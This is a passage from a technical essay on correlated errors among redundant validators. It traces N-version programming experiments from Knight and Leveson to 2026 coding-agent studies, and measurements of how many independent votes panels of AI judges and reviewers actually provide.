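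The limit also restricts ρ, which can reach 1 only when the miss rates are equal. With miss rates of 10% and 5%, ρ can't exceed 0.69, even if the worse validator misses everything that the better one misses. A team that compares pairs by ρ alone could therefore mistake a difference in accuracy for independence. Gorbett and colleagues correct for this by dividing ρ by the largest value that the two error rates allow.

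#### Better validators or less similar ones?

According to the formula, lowering either the miss rates or the correlation reduces joint misses. When two validators have the same miss rate *p* and a positive ρ, halving both miss rates always reduces joint misses by more than halving ρ does. The difference is p²(3 − ρ)/4, which grows with *p*, so the choice matters most for weak validators.

Suppose two reviewers each miss two-thirds of defects, and the correlation between their misses (ρ) is 0.4. Both miss 53% of defects. Halving the correlation lowers this to 49%, while halving the miss rates lowers it to 20%. For two validators that each miss only 1% of defects, with the same correlation, the two changes have nearly the same effect. Joint misses fall from 0.41% to 0.21% if the correlation is halved and to 0.20% if the miss rates are.

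Gorbett and colleagues found that correlation had a small effect in their data, which consisted of factual and logical claims, not code. When they read verdicts from the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the average ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

Improving accuracy may help less than this comparison suggests, because the comparison holds ρ fixed while the miss rates fall, and real improvements may raise ρ. In the blind-spot example, suppose better prompts cut each validator's miss rate from 10% to 6% but don't reduce the 5% that all of them miss. Joint misses fall only from 5.3% to 5.0%, and ρ rises from 0.47 to 0.82. Littlewood raises the same concern about the β-factor, which could grow as components improve if the improvements mainly remove faults that the components don't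 share. He adds that there is little hard evidence either way.

A team more often has to choose a partner for a validator it already uses. Suppose that validator misses 10% of defects. If the partner also misses 10%, with a ρ of 0.5, both will miss the same 5.5% of defects. A less similar partner, with a ρ of 0.2, lowers that joint-miss rate as long as it misses fewer than about 28% of defects on its own. The calculation leaves out false alarms, which a weaker partner may also raise more often.

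### The effective number of votes

For larger panels, one number can summarise how much information correlated votes contain. Suppose that *k* validators have equal miss rates and that every pair has the same error correlation ρ. If each validator's error has variance *v*, the average of their errors has variance (v/k)·(1 + (k − 1)ρ). The average of *n* independent errors has variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes,

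n = k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ).

If ρ is 0, *k* validators count as *k* votes, and if ρ is 1 they count as one. As the panel grows, the effective number of votes approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ. With a ρ of 0.2, nine validators count as about 3.5 votes, and no panel counts as more than 5. Kohli, who takes the formula from the statistics of survey sampling, found an average correlation of 0.391 among nine AI judges. Those nine count as 2.18 votes, and a panel of any size with the same correlation would count as at most about 2.6.

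The formula gives the variance of an average, so it applies directly when a team averages scores. The accuracy of a majority vote depends on how often more than half of the validators err on the same item. The formula alone does not give that frequency, because pairwise correlations do not determine it.

Two panels can have the same ρ and the same individual miss rates but different majority miss rates. In the two hypothetical panels described here, each of three validators misses 10% of defects. In the first panel, all three miss the same 5%, and each misses another 5% that the other two catch, so the majority misses 5%. In the second, each pair misses a different 5% that the third validator catches. Each validator belongs to two pairs, so it still misses 10%, but the majority misses 15%, which is worse than any single validator. In both panels, every pair jointly misses 5% of defects, so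 ρ is 0.44 and the effective number of votes is 1.6.

Kohli measures majority accuracy separately by comparing the real panel with simulated judges that make the same kinds of errors but vote independently. A team with labelled test cases can simply count how often the majority is wrong.

### Why separate work does not make errors independent

Validators that never communicate can still err together, as the earlier discussion of easy and hard defects showed. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a government that asks its economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is coming and forbids them to talk to each other. The advisers still read the same published figures and rely on the same theories. If the figures make the banks look healthier than they are, most reasonable advisers will get the answer wrong.

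Their errors would be independent if one held all such common causes fixed. Among cases with the same evidence and background theories, knowing that one adviser was wrong would not help predict whether another was. But Condorcet's theorem also requires each voter to be more likely right than wrong. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, once the evidence is fixed, it will mislead in some cases, and each voter will then be more likely wrong than right. Holding more common causes fixed makes independence more plausible, but makes it less plausible that voters are competent in every case. In the blind-spot example, errors are independent within each kind of defect, but no validator is competent on the 5% that everyone misses.

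#### Eckhardt and Lee's model

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, mathematically modeled how shared errors affect N-version programming, in which several teams write programs from one specification and the system takes the majority output. They considered the population of programs that programmers might write for a given specification. For each input *x*, θ(x) is the share of those programs that fail on it. Later authors call θ the difficulty function because it is high on inputs where most programmers make mistakes.

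Independent development then means drawing programs from this population at random, without regard to each other. This is as much separation as anyone could ask for. On a given input *x*, two such programs both fail with probability θ(x)². But users supply many different inputs, so the joint failure rate is the average of θ² over all of them, and by the definition of variance

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

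E[θ] is the average failure rate of one program, so E[θ]² is the rate at which two programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee point out that a low failure rate is therefore no sign of independence, which depends on how evenly the failures are spread across inputs.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give a small invented case with five possible inputs:

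| Input | Share of use | θ | Share × θ | Share × θ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| 3 | 0.4% | 0.6 | 0.0024 | 0.00144 |
| 4 | 0.45% | 0.7 | 0.00315 | 0.002205 |
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.3 | 0.00015 | 0.000045 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.0058 | 0.0037 |

A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time, and two randomly chosen programs both fail 0.37% of the time. That is about 110 times the rate expected if they failed independently, which is 0.0058² = 0.0034%. When one program fails, the input is almost certainly a hard one, so the chance that the other also fails rises from 0.58% to 64%.

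The model also applies to validators, with defects in place of inputs and misses in place of failures. Here θ is the share of all the validators a team might have used that would miss a given defect. In the earlier example, two reviewers each missed easy defects 5% of the time and hard defects 35% of the time. The variance of θ in that example is 0.15² = 2.25%, which equals the gap between the expected 4% and the actual 6.25% rate at which both reviewers miss a defect.

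To model majority votes, Eckhardt and Lee assumed several plausible patterns of θ because they had no measurements of it. In one pattern, the average program failed on 2 in 10,000 inputs, and no input caused more than a tenth of the programs to fail. If failures were independent, a majority vote of five programs would fail on fewer than one in a billion inputs, but under the assumed pattern it took seventeen programs to reach that rate.

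If more than half of all programs fail on some input, a larger panel is more likely to get it wrong, and as the panel grows, its overall failure rate approaches the share of such inputs. In the example by Littlewood and colleagues, most programs fail on inputs 3 and 4. A majority vote of three programs would fail 0.63% of the time, slightly more often than a single program, and a very large panel would fail 0.85% of the time. Eckhardt and Lee also constructed a case in which reliability was highest with seven versions and fell as more were added.

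They proved that a majority is on average at least as good as a single program if each value of θ below one half is at least as common among inputs as its mirror image above one half. For example, inputs on which 40% of programs fail must be at least as common as inputs on which 60% fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls essentially the same condition for juries a "tendency to competence". Dietrich and Spiekermann show that, under defensible assumptions of this sort, large groups do better than small ones but remain fallible, which is a much more believable conclusion than Condorcet's.

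#### Different methods with different difficulties

Eckhardt and Lee's result looks bleak, since it rules out anything better than independence. But it assumes that all programs come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that have to use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method has its own difficulty function, and for one program from method A and one from method B,

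P(both fail) = E[θ_A]·E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose a reviewer misses 5% of one half of all defects and 35% of the other half, while a test generator misses 35% of the first half and 5% of the second. Each misses 20% overall. In each half, the share that both miss is 0.05 × 0.35, so they jointly miss 1.75% of all defects, less than half of the 4% expected under independence.

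Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application, although Littlewood and Miller calculated one from the data of a rather contrived experiment. To check for one, a team would need to know θ for each method, which means running many validators of each kind on the same defects.

Using different methods can help even when the covariance is positive. Because (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative, a mixed pair's joint-miss rate is at most the average of the rates for two As and for two Bs. If two As and two Bs perform equally well, a mixed pair does at least as well as either. If B is much weaker, two As may still beat the mixed pair. This could explain why Sion and April found that a fresh session of the producer's model caught more seeded defects than a model from another developer.

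The guarantee for pairs also assumes that a defect gets through only if both validators miss it. It does not extend to a majority of three, for which Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule about the best mix of methods. In the panel where each pair of validators had its own blind spot, the three members in effect used different methods, and the majority missed 15% of defects. If all three had copied one member exactly, the majority would have missed only 10%. The different methods would have been a clear advantage if a single rejection had been enough to block a change, because no defect escaped all three validators.

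## Several programs written from one specification

Engineers studied shared errors long before AI reviewers existed, through N-version programming, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis introduced in 1977. They borrowed the idea from hardware, where two working copies of a component can outvote a third that breaks. Copies of a program all contain the same mistakes, so Chen and Avizienis proposed having *N* teams each write their own version without contact with the others, and a voter pass on the majority output. The scheme depends on the conjecture that programmers who work separately will seldom make the same mistake.

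Programs are easier to study than reviewers, because a researcher can run dozens of them on a million inputs and count how often they fail on the same input. In these experiments, a *fault* is a mistake in the code, and a *failure* is a wrong output on a particular input.

By the mid-1980s Airbus and the Swedish railways were using two-version forms of the technique. Two programs controlled the slats and flaps of the A310, and the system disconnected if they disagreed. In the Gothenburg area, a disagreement turned the railway signals red. Some advocates also expected to save money, since a vote might make up for less reliable versions and agreement between versions might replace checking test results by hand. One suggested ordering programs by post from hobbyists. All of this depended on the versions failing independently, which nobody had tested rigorously.

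### Knight and Leveson's experiment

For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each write a Pascal program for a simple anti-missile system. Each program receives up to 100 radar points and checks fifteen geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius. It combines the results according to a table of settings and returns 241 true-or-false values, one of which is the decision to launch.

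The students had fifteen worked examples to test against, and a program entered the experiment once it had passed 200 random tests. All 27 then ran on the same million random inputs. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 values differed from those of a trusted "gold" program. Twenty-three programs, including six that never failed, were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. The worst program failed 9,656 times.

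The independence test starts from these individual failure rates, p₁ to p₂₇. If failures are independent, the chance that no program fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇).

Let P₀ be the chance that no program fails on an input, and P₁ the chance that exactly one does. P₁ is the sum, over all 27 programs, of the chance that the given program fails and the other 26 do not. The chance that two or more fail together is then P_more = 1 − P₀ − P₁. The blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* uses the published failure rates to calculate that, if the programs failed independently, this would happen on about 127 of a million inputs. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 such inputs.

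To rule out chance, they divided the excess by its standard deviation under independence, about 11 inputs. The result, *z*, was 100.51, and anything above 2.33 would have rejected independence at the 99% level. At least three programs failed on 704 of the 1,255 inputs, and eight failed on two of them. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and a particular Irvine program also failed on all of them. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

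The students made 45 faults in total, and about half of these involved two or more programs. One condition requires checking whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student checked for only one of these angles. Because the rest of their code differed, one affected program failed 231 times and another only 37, but the first failed whenever the second did.

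Majority voting compares only outputs, so faults affect it only through the failures they cause. A shared fault does not always cause shared failures. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the task required. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of their programs, but it made more than one of them fail together on only eight inputs. Knight and Leveson later reported that faults in unrelated parts of two programs could also make both fail on the same inputs.

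### The dispute over the result

Avizienis and three of his former students objected to the experiment for years. They said that the programmers had worked casually, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the task was too small to allow real diversity. They also pointed to their own study at UCLA, in which six teams wrote flight-control software in six languages and produced few identical faults.

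In 1990, Knight and Leveson answered the criticisms one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They argued that the UCLA group had never tested independence, because it had counted identical faults without measuring how often its programs failed together. They also said the student programs were more reliable than those in the earlier UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. A NASA team that included one of the critics, John Kelly, had since run a similar analysis on 20 programs developed by a method close to UCLA's. It had also rejected independence.

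Knight and Leveson answered the criticism about diversity by making the same criticism of UCLA's work. Their own specification was six pages long because it described only what the program had to do. UCLA's was 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, partly so that the voter could compare the programs while they were running. Such detail reduces misunderstandings, but it also makes the programs more alike.

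They had the stronger argument, partly because they claimed so little. They concluded only that independence did not hold for this task and that nobody should assume it when calculating the reliability of a critical system, and they never said that voting was useless.

A more serious objection is that the task itself may exaggerate shared failures because it hides so many errors, as Bishop (1995) explains in *Review of Software Design Diversity*. Each program joins its fifteen conditions with ANDs and ORs. If two conditions are joined by OR and the first is met, the result is true even when the program gets the second one wrong. The error shows only when the first condition is not met, which happens on the same inputs for every program.

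Suppose two programs each get the second condition wrong on 1% of inputs, independently, and the first condition hides the error 90% of the time. Each program then visibly fails on 0.1% of inputs. If these visible failures were independent, both programs would fail together on 0.0001% of inputs. They actually do so on 0.001%, ten times as often, although the programmers shared no mistake. Bishop calculates that in the anti-missile task this effect could raise coincident failures ten- to a hundredfold, enough to account for the tenfold excess that Knight and Leveson found.

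Masking can't be the whole explanation, because the students did make some of the same mistakes. The NASA programs, which processed readings from motion sensors, left little room for masking, yet shared faults still limited how much voting helped. Bishop reports that the average group of three still failed a quarter as often as a single program.

### The same task for coding agents

Four decades later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to AI agents. They used five coding tools (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) running 23 models between them, and had each model write one program each in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 programs.

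Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. The other 21 failed mostly for reasons unrelated to the geometry, since twelve agents never produced the required program, five programs crashed immediately, and four gave a wrong answer. The 48 then ran on a million random inputs, with a new reference program as the oracle.

The table compares these results with the students' results. The figure for student triples (groups of three programs that vote) comes from *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000), which reanalysed the 1986 data.

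| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Mean failures per program | about 700 | 387 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, expected under independence | 127 | 115 |
| Mean failures per voting triple | 37 | 131 |

The agents' programs did not fail independently either (*z* = 29.20). They had 3.7 times as many coincident failures as expected under independence, compared with ten times for the students' programs. Comparing these ratios is misleading because adding a program that fails on the same inputs as many others leaves the number of inputs with coincident failures unchanged, while the number expected under independence grows with every new pair. Within each language, where there are fewer pairs, Ron and colleagues counted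 419 coincident failures, against 24 expected for Python, 5 for Rust and 3 for Pascal.

Almost all the coincidences come from one mistake in geometry. Two of the fifteen conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The right test finds the smallest circle that encloses the points. Many of the agents instead computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three points and can be much larger. For example, a circle of radius 5 centred on (5, 0) contains the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the permitted radius is 6, a program that uses the circumcircle will wrongly report that the points do not fit.

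Agents made this mistake in all three languages and with several of the tools. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 81 of the 146 written in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 87 of the 158 written with different tools. Changing the language or the tool evidently did little to change how a model handles circles.

### What voting removed

Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible triples from the 48 programs and took the majority output on each input. Mean failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a triple, and 11,844 triples (68%) never failed. The researchers call this the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

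The paper doesn't analyse where the improvement came from, but its published counts make it possible to calculate this. The worst program failed 10,469 times. Averaged over all 48 programs, those failures account for 218 of the mean 387 failures per program.

Suppose that 18 of the 48 programs share a fault that makes them fail on the same 419 inputs. A triple keeps the fault if at least two of its members have it. There are 153 ways to choose two of the 18 and 30 ways to add a program without the fault, which makes 4,590 triples. Another 816 triples consist entirely of programs with the fault. Together, 5,406 triples keep the fault, and if no other triple ever fails, the mean number of failures per triple is 5,406 × 419 / 17,296, or about 131.

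The calculation also matches the paper's other data. If two further programs share failures on ten other inputs, another 46 triples fail on those ten. The mean is then 130.99, the number of triples that never fail is 17,296 − 5,406 − 46 = 11,844, and the number of coincident inputs is 419 + 10 = 429, all exactly as published. The paper's correlations between pairs of programs fit too, and they imply that the outlier is one of the 18.

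The 387 mean failures have two main sources. About 230 occurred in only one program, usually the outlier, and voting removed all of them. The other 157 came from the shared fault, and voting reduced these only to 131. Much of the headline improvement is therefore protection against a single very bad program. That protection is useful, but any vote should provide it, and it shows little about how well voting works against a shared mistake.

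Larger panels would fail less often here, because fewer than half of the programs have the fault. By the same calculation, the average panel of five would fail on 111 inputs, and a vote of all 48 programs would never fail. If 30 of the 48 programs shared a fault, adding voters would make failures more common, as Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts for any input on which most programs fail.

The average agent-written program failed a little more than half as often as the average student program, but the average agent triple failed more than three times as often as the average student triple. Voting cut the students' failures 19-fold and the agents' threefold. The agents made more similar mistakes than the students did. The circle fault affected 18 of the 48 agent programs, whereas, according to Bishop, no single fault occurred in more than 4 of the 27 student programs.

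The exact numbers are weak evidence of how often models fail together, because nearly all of the agents' coincident failures come from one geometric misconception. The experiment is therefore little more than one observation of how widely models can share a mistake. On another task, the models might share no such misconception, or most of them might share one. Ron and colleagues also generated only one program per combination, and a second run would have given different counts.

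### Twelve models on 224 problems

A month after the replication, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) published a larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. Each prompt was a plain instruction, a request to reason step by step, or a request for an unconventional solution. Each model wrote five programs for every combination of problem, language and prompt. The researchers discarded the 40.8% that failed three basic tests and had groups of three or five of the remaining programs vote.

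A program or a group counted as reliable on a problem only if it passed every test. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. To judge how much shared failures had reduced the benefit of voting, Nogueira and colleagues divided the actual gain in reliability by the gain each group would have made if its members had failed independently. For example, if single programs average 0.80 and a vote reaches 0.84 where independence would have given 0.90, the ratio is 0.4.

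| How the group was formed | Groups of three | Groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| One model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| One language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| One kind of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Different kinds of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Changing the model helped most, changing the language helped somewhat, and changing the prompt hardly mattered, so telling one model to be creative is a poor way to get independent programs. All twelve models gained more from being grouped with other models than with more samples of their own work. But even groups of different models achieved less than half the gain that independence would have allowed, and going from three programs to five did not raise that share.

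The gain from voting also depended on which models were paired. OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least similar failures of any pair, and groups drawn from those two achieved 59% of the possible gain with three programs and 69% with five. Groups of five programs from two weak models, Ministral 3 and a small Qwen coding model, did worse than the models' individual programs.

A group can realise more of the possible gain without being more reliable, and no mixed group beat the best single model. The most reliable pair, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-OSS, reached 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98.

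#### Edge cases and hidden causes

The failures were more alike on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, than on ordinary tests. Nogueira and colleagues scored each pair of programs by how many standard deviations their shared failures exceeded the number expected by chance. The average score was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. This overstates the difference, because the score grows with the number of tests, and each problem had ten ordinary tests and about twenty edge cases. The score equals the error correlation φ multiplied by √(T − 1), where T is the number of tests, so the averages correspond to correlations of roughly 0.68 and 0.77, a much smaller gap.

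The baseline also treats every test within a category as equally hard. Some of the measured correlation, and some of the gap between the expected and actual gain from voting, will therefore reflect hard tests rather than any particular similarity between the models. This makes no difference to a team that has to rely on the vote, since the programs fail together either way.

The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs from fifteen problems. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of the programs had the same underlying flaw. They relied on overall quantities, such as a grid's dimensions, when the task was to work out from the grid's layout which values were connected. Counting distinct failure patterns would therefore exaggerate how many different mistakes the models made. In another problem, 254 programs ran out of time on large inputs because they used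 a slow method instead of a direct formula. Four models wrote 209 of these programs.

The study left out the largest frontier models, and several of the twelve it tested, such as Claude 3 Haiku, were already old. The problems date from 2021, so some may have been in the training data. The researchers also removed problems that nearly every program solved or nearly every program failed, leaving those where voting can make the most difference. On the other hand, contest problems are short and precise and have a single right answer. Nogueira and colleagues argue that this should make independent failures easier to achieve than in ordinary software, where requirements are often vague.

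### Ambiguous specifications

Every version in these experiments starts from the same specification, so a gap in it can mislead all of the programmers at once. Bishop found that the specification was the main cause of common faults in most of the early experiments. In a German experiment with reactor-protection software, 12 of the 104 faults came from the specification. After acceptance testing, 18 faults remained, and 10 of them came from the specification. It makes sense that testing missed most of the specification faults, because someone who writes tests from an ambiguous sentence can misread it in the same way as the programmers.

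The Project on Diverse Software, in which teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote versions of another reactor-protection program, is a more extreme case. The programmers were experienced, and every fault found when the programs were compared came from an omission or ambiguity in the requirements. However, the teams often interpreted the same gap differently. Five of the faults occurred in only one program, and two occurred in two programs.

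An ambiguity is therefore most dangerous when all the agents resolve it the same way. Suppose an online shop has five agents write the free-shipping function from the first section. If three of them give members abroad free shipping, the majority vote will select the wrong output. But the five programs will disagree about a member abroad, and that disagreement shows the shop which sentence to clarify. A system that only passes on the majority output discards this information. Ron and colleagues propose research on using such failures to find and repair ambiguous specifications automatically.

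The role of ambiguity in the anti-missile results is less clear. Knight and Leveson denied that it played a part, because they had rewritten the specification after an earlier experiment exposed problems in it. They attributed the shared faults to gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry and numerical computing. Tockey (2026) disagrees in *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, a post to a mailing list on system safety. He says the most common faults in a later analysis of the same programs included boundary cases that the specification left open. He adds that models learn from human code, so one should expect them to repeat the usual human defects.

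The replication partly supports each side. Its introduction attributes most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but its detailed analysis does not support this. The question of whether three points fit inside a circle is clear, and the agents that used the circumcircle answered it wrongly. Ron and colleagues did find one real ambiguity in how to measure an angle. Two readings are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different answers in borderline cases at limited precision. The reference program uses one of them, so a program that uses the other counts as failing.

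Better specifications help. Bishop reports that relatively formal notations reduced ambiguity, and that in later experiments researchers sent every correction of the specification to all the teams and checked that the teams had acted on it. In one of these experiments, a flight-control project by the University of Iowa and Rockwell, no specification faults remained after acceptance testing. Writing several specifications is riskier, because they may not mean the same thing. Clarity alone doesn't make failures independent. The contest problems in the study by Nogueira and colleagues were precise, but the models still failed on the same tests.

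### When correlated programs are still worth having

A vote can be worth its cost even if the programs are far from independent. Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, concluded that several versions running in parallel are more reliable than the best single program engineers knew how to build, and cheaper in the long run where failures are expensive. Littlewood and colleagues explain that if a vote among three ordinary programs reduces failures by a larger factor than the most careful development process would, the three programs are the better purchase. The 19-fold improvement in the student data is the kind of evidence that would support this argument.

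Hatton also expected the advantage of voting to grow as programs improve. Littlewood and colleagues checked this by removing the worst student programs one at a time and recalculating the benefit. It fell from 19-fold to sevenfold after four removals, then rose unevenly to 92-fold after fifteen, which broadly agrees with Hatton. The NASA programs showed the opposite trend. Voting improved reliability 64-fold under test conditions where single programs failed 0.6% of the time, but only twofold where they failed 0.004% of the time. Neither experiment was designed to answer this question, and Littlewood and colleagues conclude that it is hardly possible to know in advance which trend will apply.

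The blog post *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) summarises a 2001 article in which the computer scientist Lui Sha argued that a fixed budget of time and money is almost always better spent on one program than on three that vote. Coding agents weaken this argument because extra programs now cost little to write, but a team must still run and maintain all the versions and decide what to do when they disagree.

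The two 2026 studies support Hatton when a team must choose a program without knowing which one is good. In the replication, the average triple failed a third as often as the average program. No triple failed on more than 419 inputs, while one program failed on 10,469. The contest problems show a similar but smaller gain, from 0.88 to 0.91.

They do not support him when the team can identify the best producer beforehand. GPT-OSS alone matched or beat every mixed group. In the replication, all eleven Codex programs that passed the acceptance tests handled the million inputs without a failure, so a team that had known to use Codex would have gained nothing from a vote. Nogueira and colleagues therefore advise measuring the strongest single model before paying for several.

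That measurement needs an oracle, which both studies had and most teams lack. A team could test models on older tasks with known answers and hope that the ranking carries over. If the team can't do that, a vote is a reasonable way to guard against picking a bad program, and it works better with programs from different models than with several from one. Neither study compared voting among three programs with putting the same total effort into testing and repairing one, so Hatton's claim about cost remains untested for coding agents.

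## Panels of AI reviewers: how many separate opinions they hold

A team with only one program can't hold a vote among programs, but it can ask several AI models whether the program is correct and count their verdicts. The reliability of that count depends on how often the models make the same mistakes. Most measurements of shared mistakes come from tasks other than code review, such as language exercises and exam questions, for which researchers have large answer keys.

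### A panel of nine

Kohli tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. The main task was natural language inference, in which a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Kohli used 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people, and took the most common human label as the correct answer.

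The judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of the items. If their errors had been independent, all nine would be expected to be wrong on fewer than one item, but they were all wrong on 51. Five judges provided 1.96 effective votes on average and all nine provided 2.18, so the last four added very little.

The result was similar on two related language tasks (2.35 and 2.48 votes) and on a task where judges picked the better of two answers (1.99). Rewording the prompt or reversing the order of the labels made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the figure to 1.94, because their errors became more alike.

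More judges did not help either. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 models on the same three language tasks and found between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. When they compared the panel with the full spread of human answers instead of a single correct label, the 32 models recovered that spread about as well as two to four randomly chosen people would. The effective vote count is more relevant to a check that ends in accept or reject.

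Some of the shared errors are debatable. On 22 of the 51 items that every reviewer in Kohli's panel got wrong, fewer than half of the people had chosen the "correct" label. But ambiguity does not explain the overall result, because on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes.

Panels of people did better, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. Kohli simulated these panels by drawing ten labels per item from the 100 available. The comparison favours people because the correct label is defined as the one that people chose most often, so a misreading shared by most people would count as correct.

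### Why voting rarely beats the best judge

Kohli compared the majority verdict with the best single judge, and with the accuracy that the same nine judges would reach if they erred independently:

| Task | Majority of nine (%) | Best single judge (%) | Majority with independent errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, first collection | 72.0 | 71.8 | 94.0 |
| Inference, second collection | 77.7 | 84.2 | 91.7 |
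| Picking the likelier explanation | 88.7 | 91.2 | 96.3 |
| Picking the better answer | 92.7 | 95.5 | 99.5 |

The panel beat its best member only once, by 0.2 points, which is within the noise. On the first collection, removing any one of the six judges made the majority more accurate. The largest gain, 1.3 points, came from dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely resembled those of Claude and GPT-4o. However, Kohli identified the best judge by using the answer key on the same items used for the comparison.

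More sophisticated ways of combining the verdicts barely narrowed the gap between actual and independent voting. The Dawid–Skene method estimates each judge's error rates from the judges' agreement alone, so shared errors can inflate its estimates of their accuracy. On the first collection it scored 70.7%, below a plain majority. Weighting the judges by their known accuracy gained 0.2 points there. The best stable result on any task closed 11% of the gap. A third method, which chose weights to offset correlated errors, closed 21% on one task but did worse than a plain majority on another.

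Kohli warns that errors may be more or less correlated in code review, but a direct test on code gave a similar result. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) had AI reviewers assess pairs of candidate code changes, labelled by whether they passed a set of tests. The researchers tried votes, medians, calibrated averages, several trained models and a system that sent each case to one reviewer. The method they selected on separate calibration data scored 73.5%, the same as the strongest single reviewer. The best method in hindsight scored 74.5%, but the interval around that one-point gain included zero. The reviewers could not run the code or use other tools, so the result may not hold for agents that can.

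#### The limit on any combination

Models can be combined in many ways, such as by voting or by using a router, which sends each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gives a limit for any system that always outputs one of its members' answers. If every model is wrong on a share β of the questions, the system must be wrong on those too, so its accuracy can't exceed 1 − β. If the best single model has accuracy *a*, combining models this way can add at most (1 − β) − *a*.

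Chen had 18 models write programs for 63 hard contest problems and ran the programs against tests. All 18 failed on five problems, so β, the share of problems that every model fails, was 7.9%. The best model solved 82.5% of the problems, and a system that always picked a correct program where one existed would have solved 92.1%, so no combination of the models could have beaten the best one by more than 9.6 points. The estimate of β is rough because it rests on only five joint failures, and its 95% interval runs from 2.6% to 17.6%.

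Reaching the limit requires knowing which model to trust on each question. On a mixture of standard benchmarks, choosing perfectly among 15 models would have scored 4.4 points higher than always using the best one. Chen tested four routers, which choose a model for each question. One achieved 9% of that gain, which could be chance, and two did worse than always using the best model. The fourth, GPT-5-mini, received a summary of each model's strengths and chose the same model every time.

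A team can't work out β from how often pairs of models fail together. In a larger pool, all 67 models failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlation of every pair predicted 2.3%.

The value of β also depends on how the questions are asked. Chen's models answered 79 science questions twice, once with multiple-choice options and once without. There were ten questions that every model got wrong without the options, and none with them. When there are few options, some member of a large panel will often guess right. Reviewers have only two options, accept and reject, so a panel may look more diverse than it is because some members reject a defective change for a bad reason. Asking reviewers to name the defect would expose these rejections.

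### Does mixing model families help?

A natural response to shared errors is to draw the panel from different developers. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 openly available models from five families. The models judged claims from five datasets, which covered areas including simple facts, reading comprehension and the sentiment of film reviews. The researchers compared the models two at a time and counted the false claims that both accepted, each of which corresponds to a joint miss.

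They took verdicts from the models' internal activity as well as from their written answers. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to tell from this activity whether the model is processing a true or a false claim. A mass-mean probe compares the activity with the averages for true and for false claims, while a logistic probe is fitted directly to separate true claims from false ones as well as possible.

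| Probe | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families | Joint misses, same family (%) | Joint misses, different families (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8 | 8.9 |
| Logistic | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4 | 8.9 |

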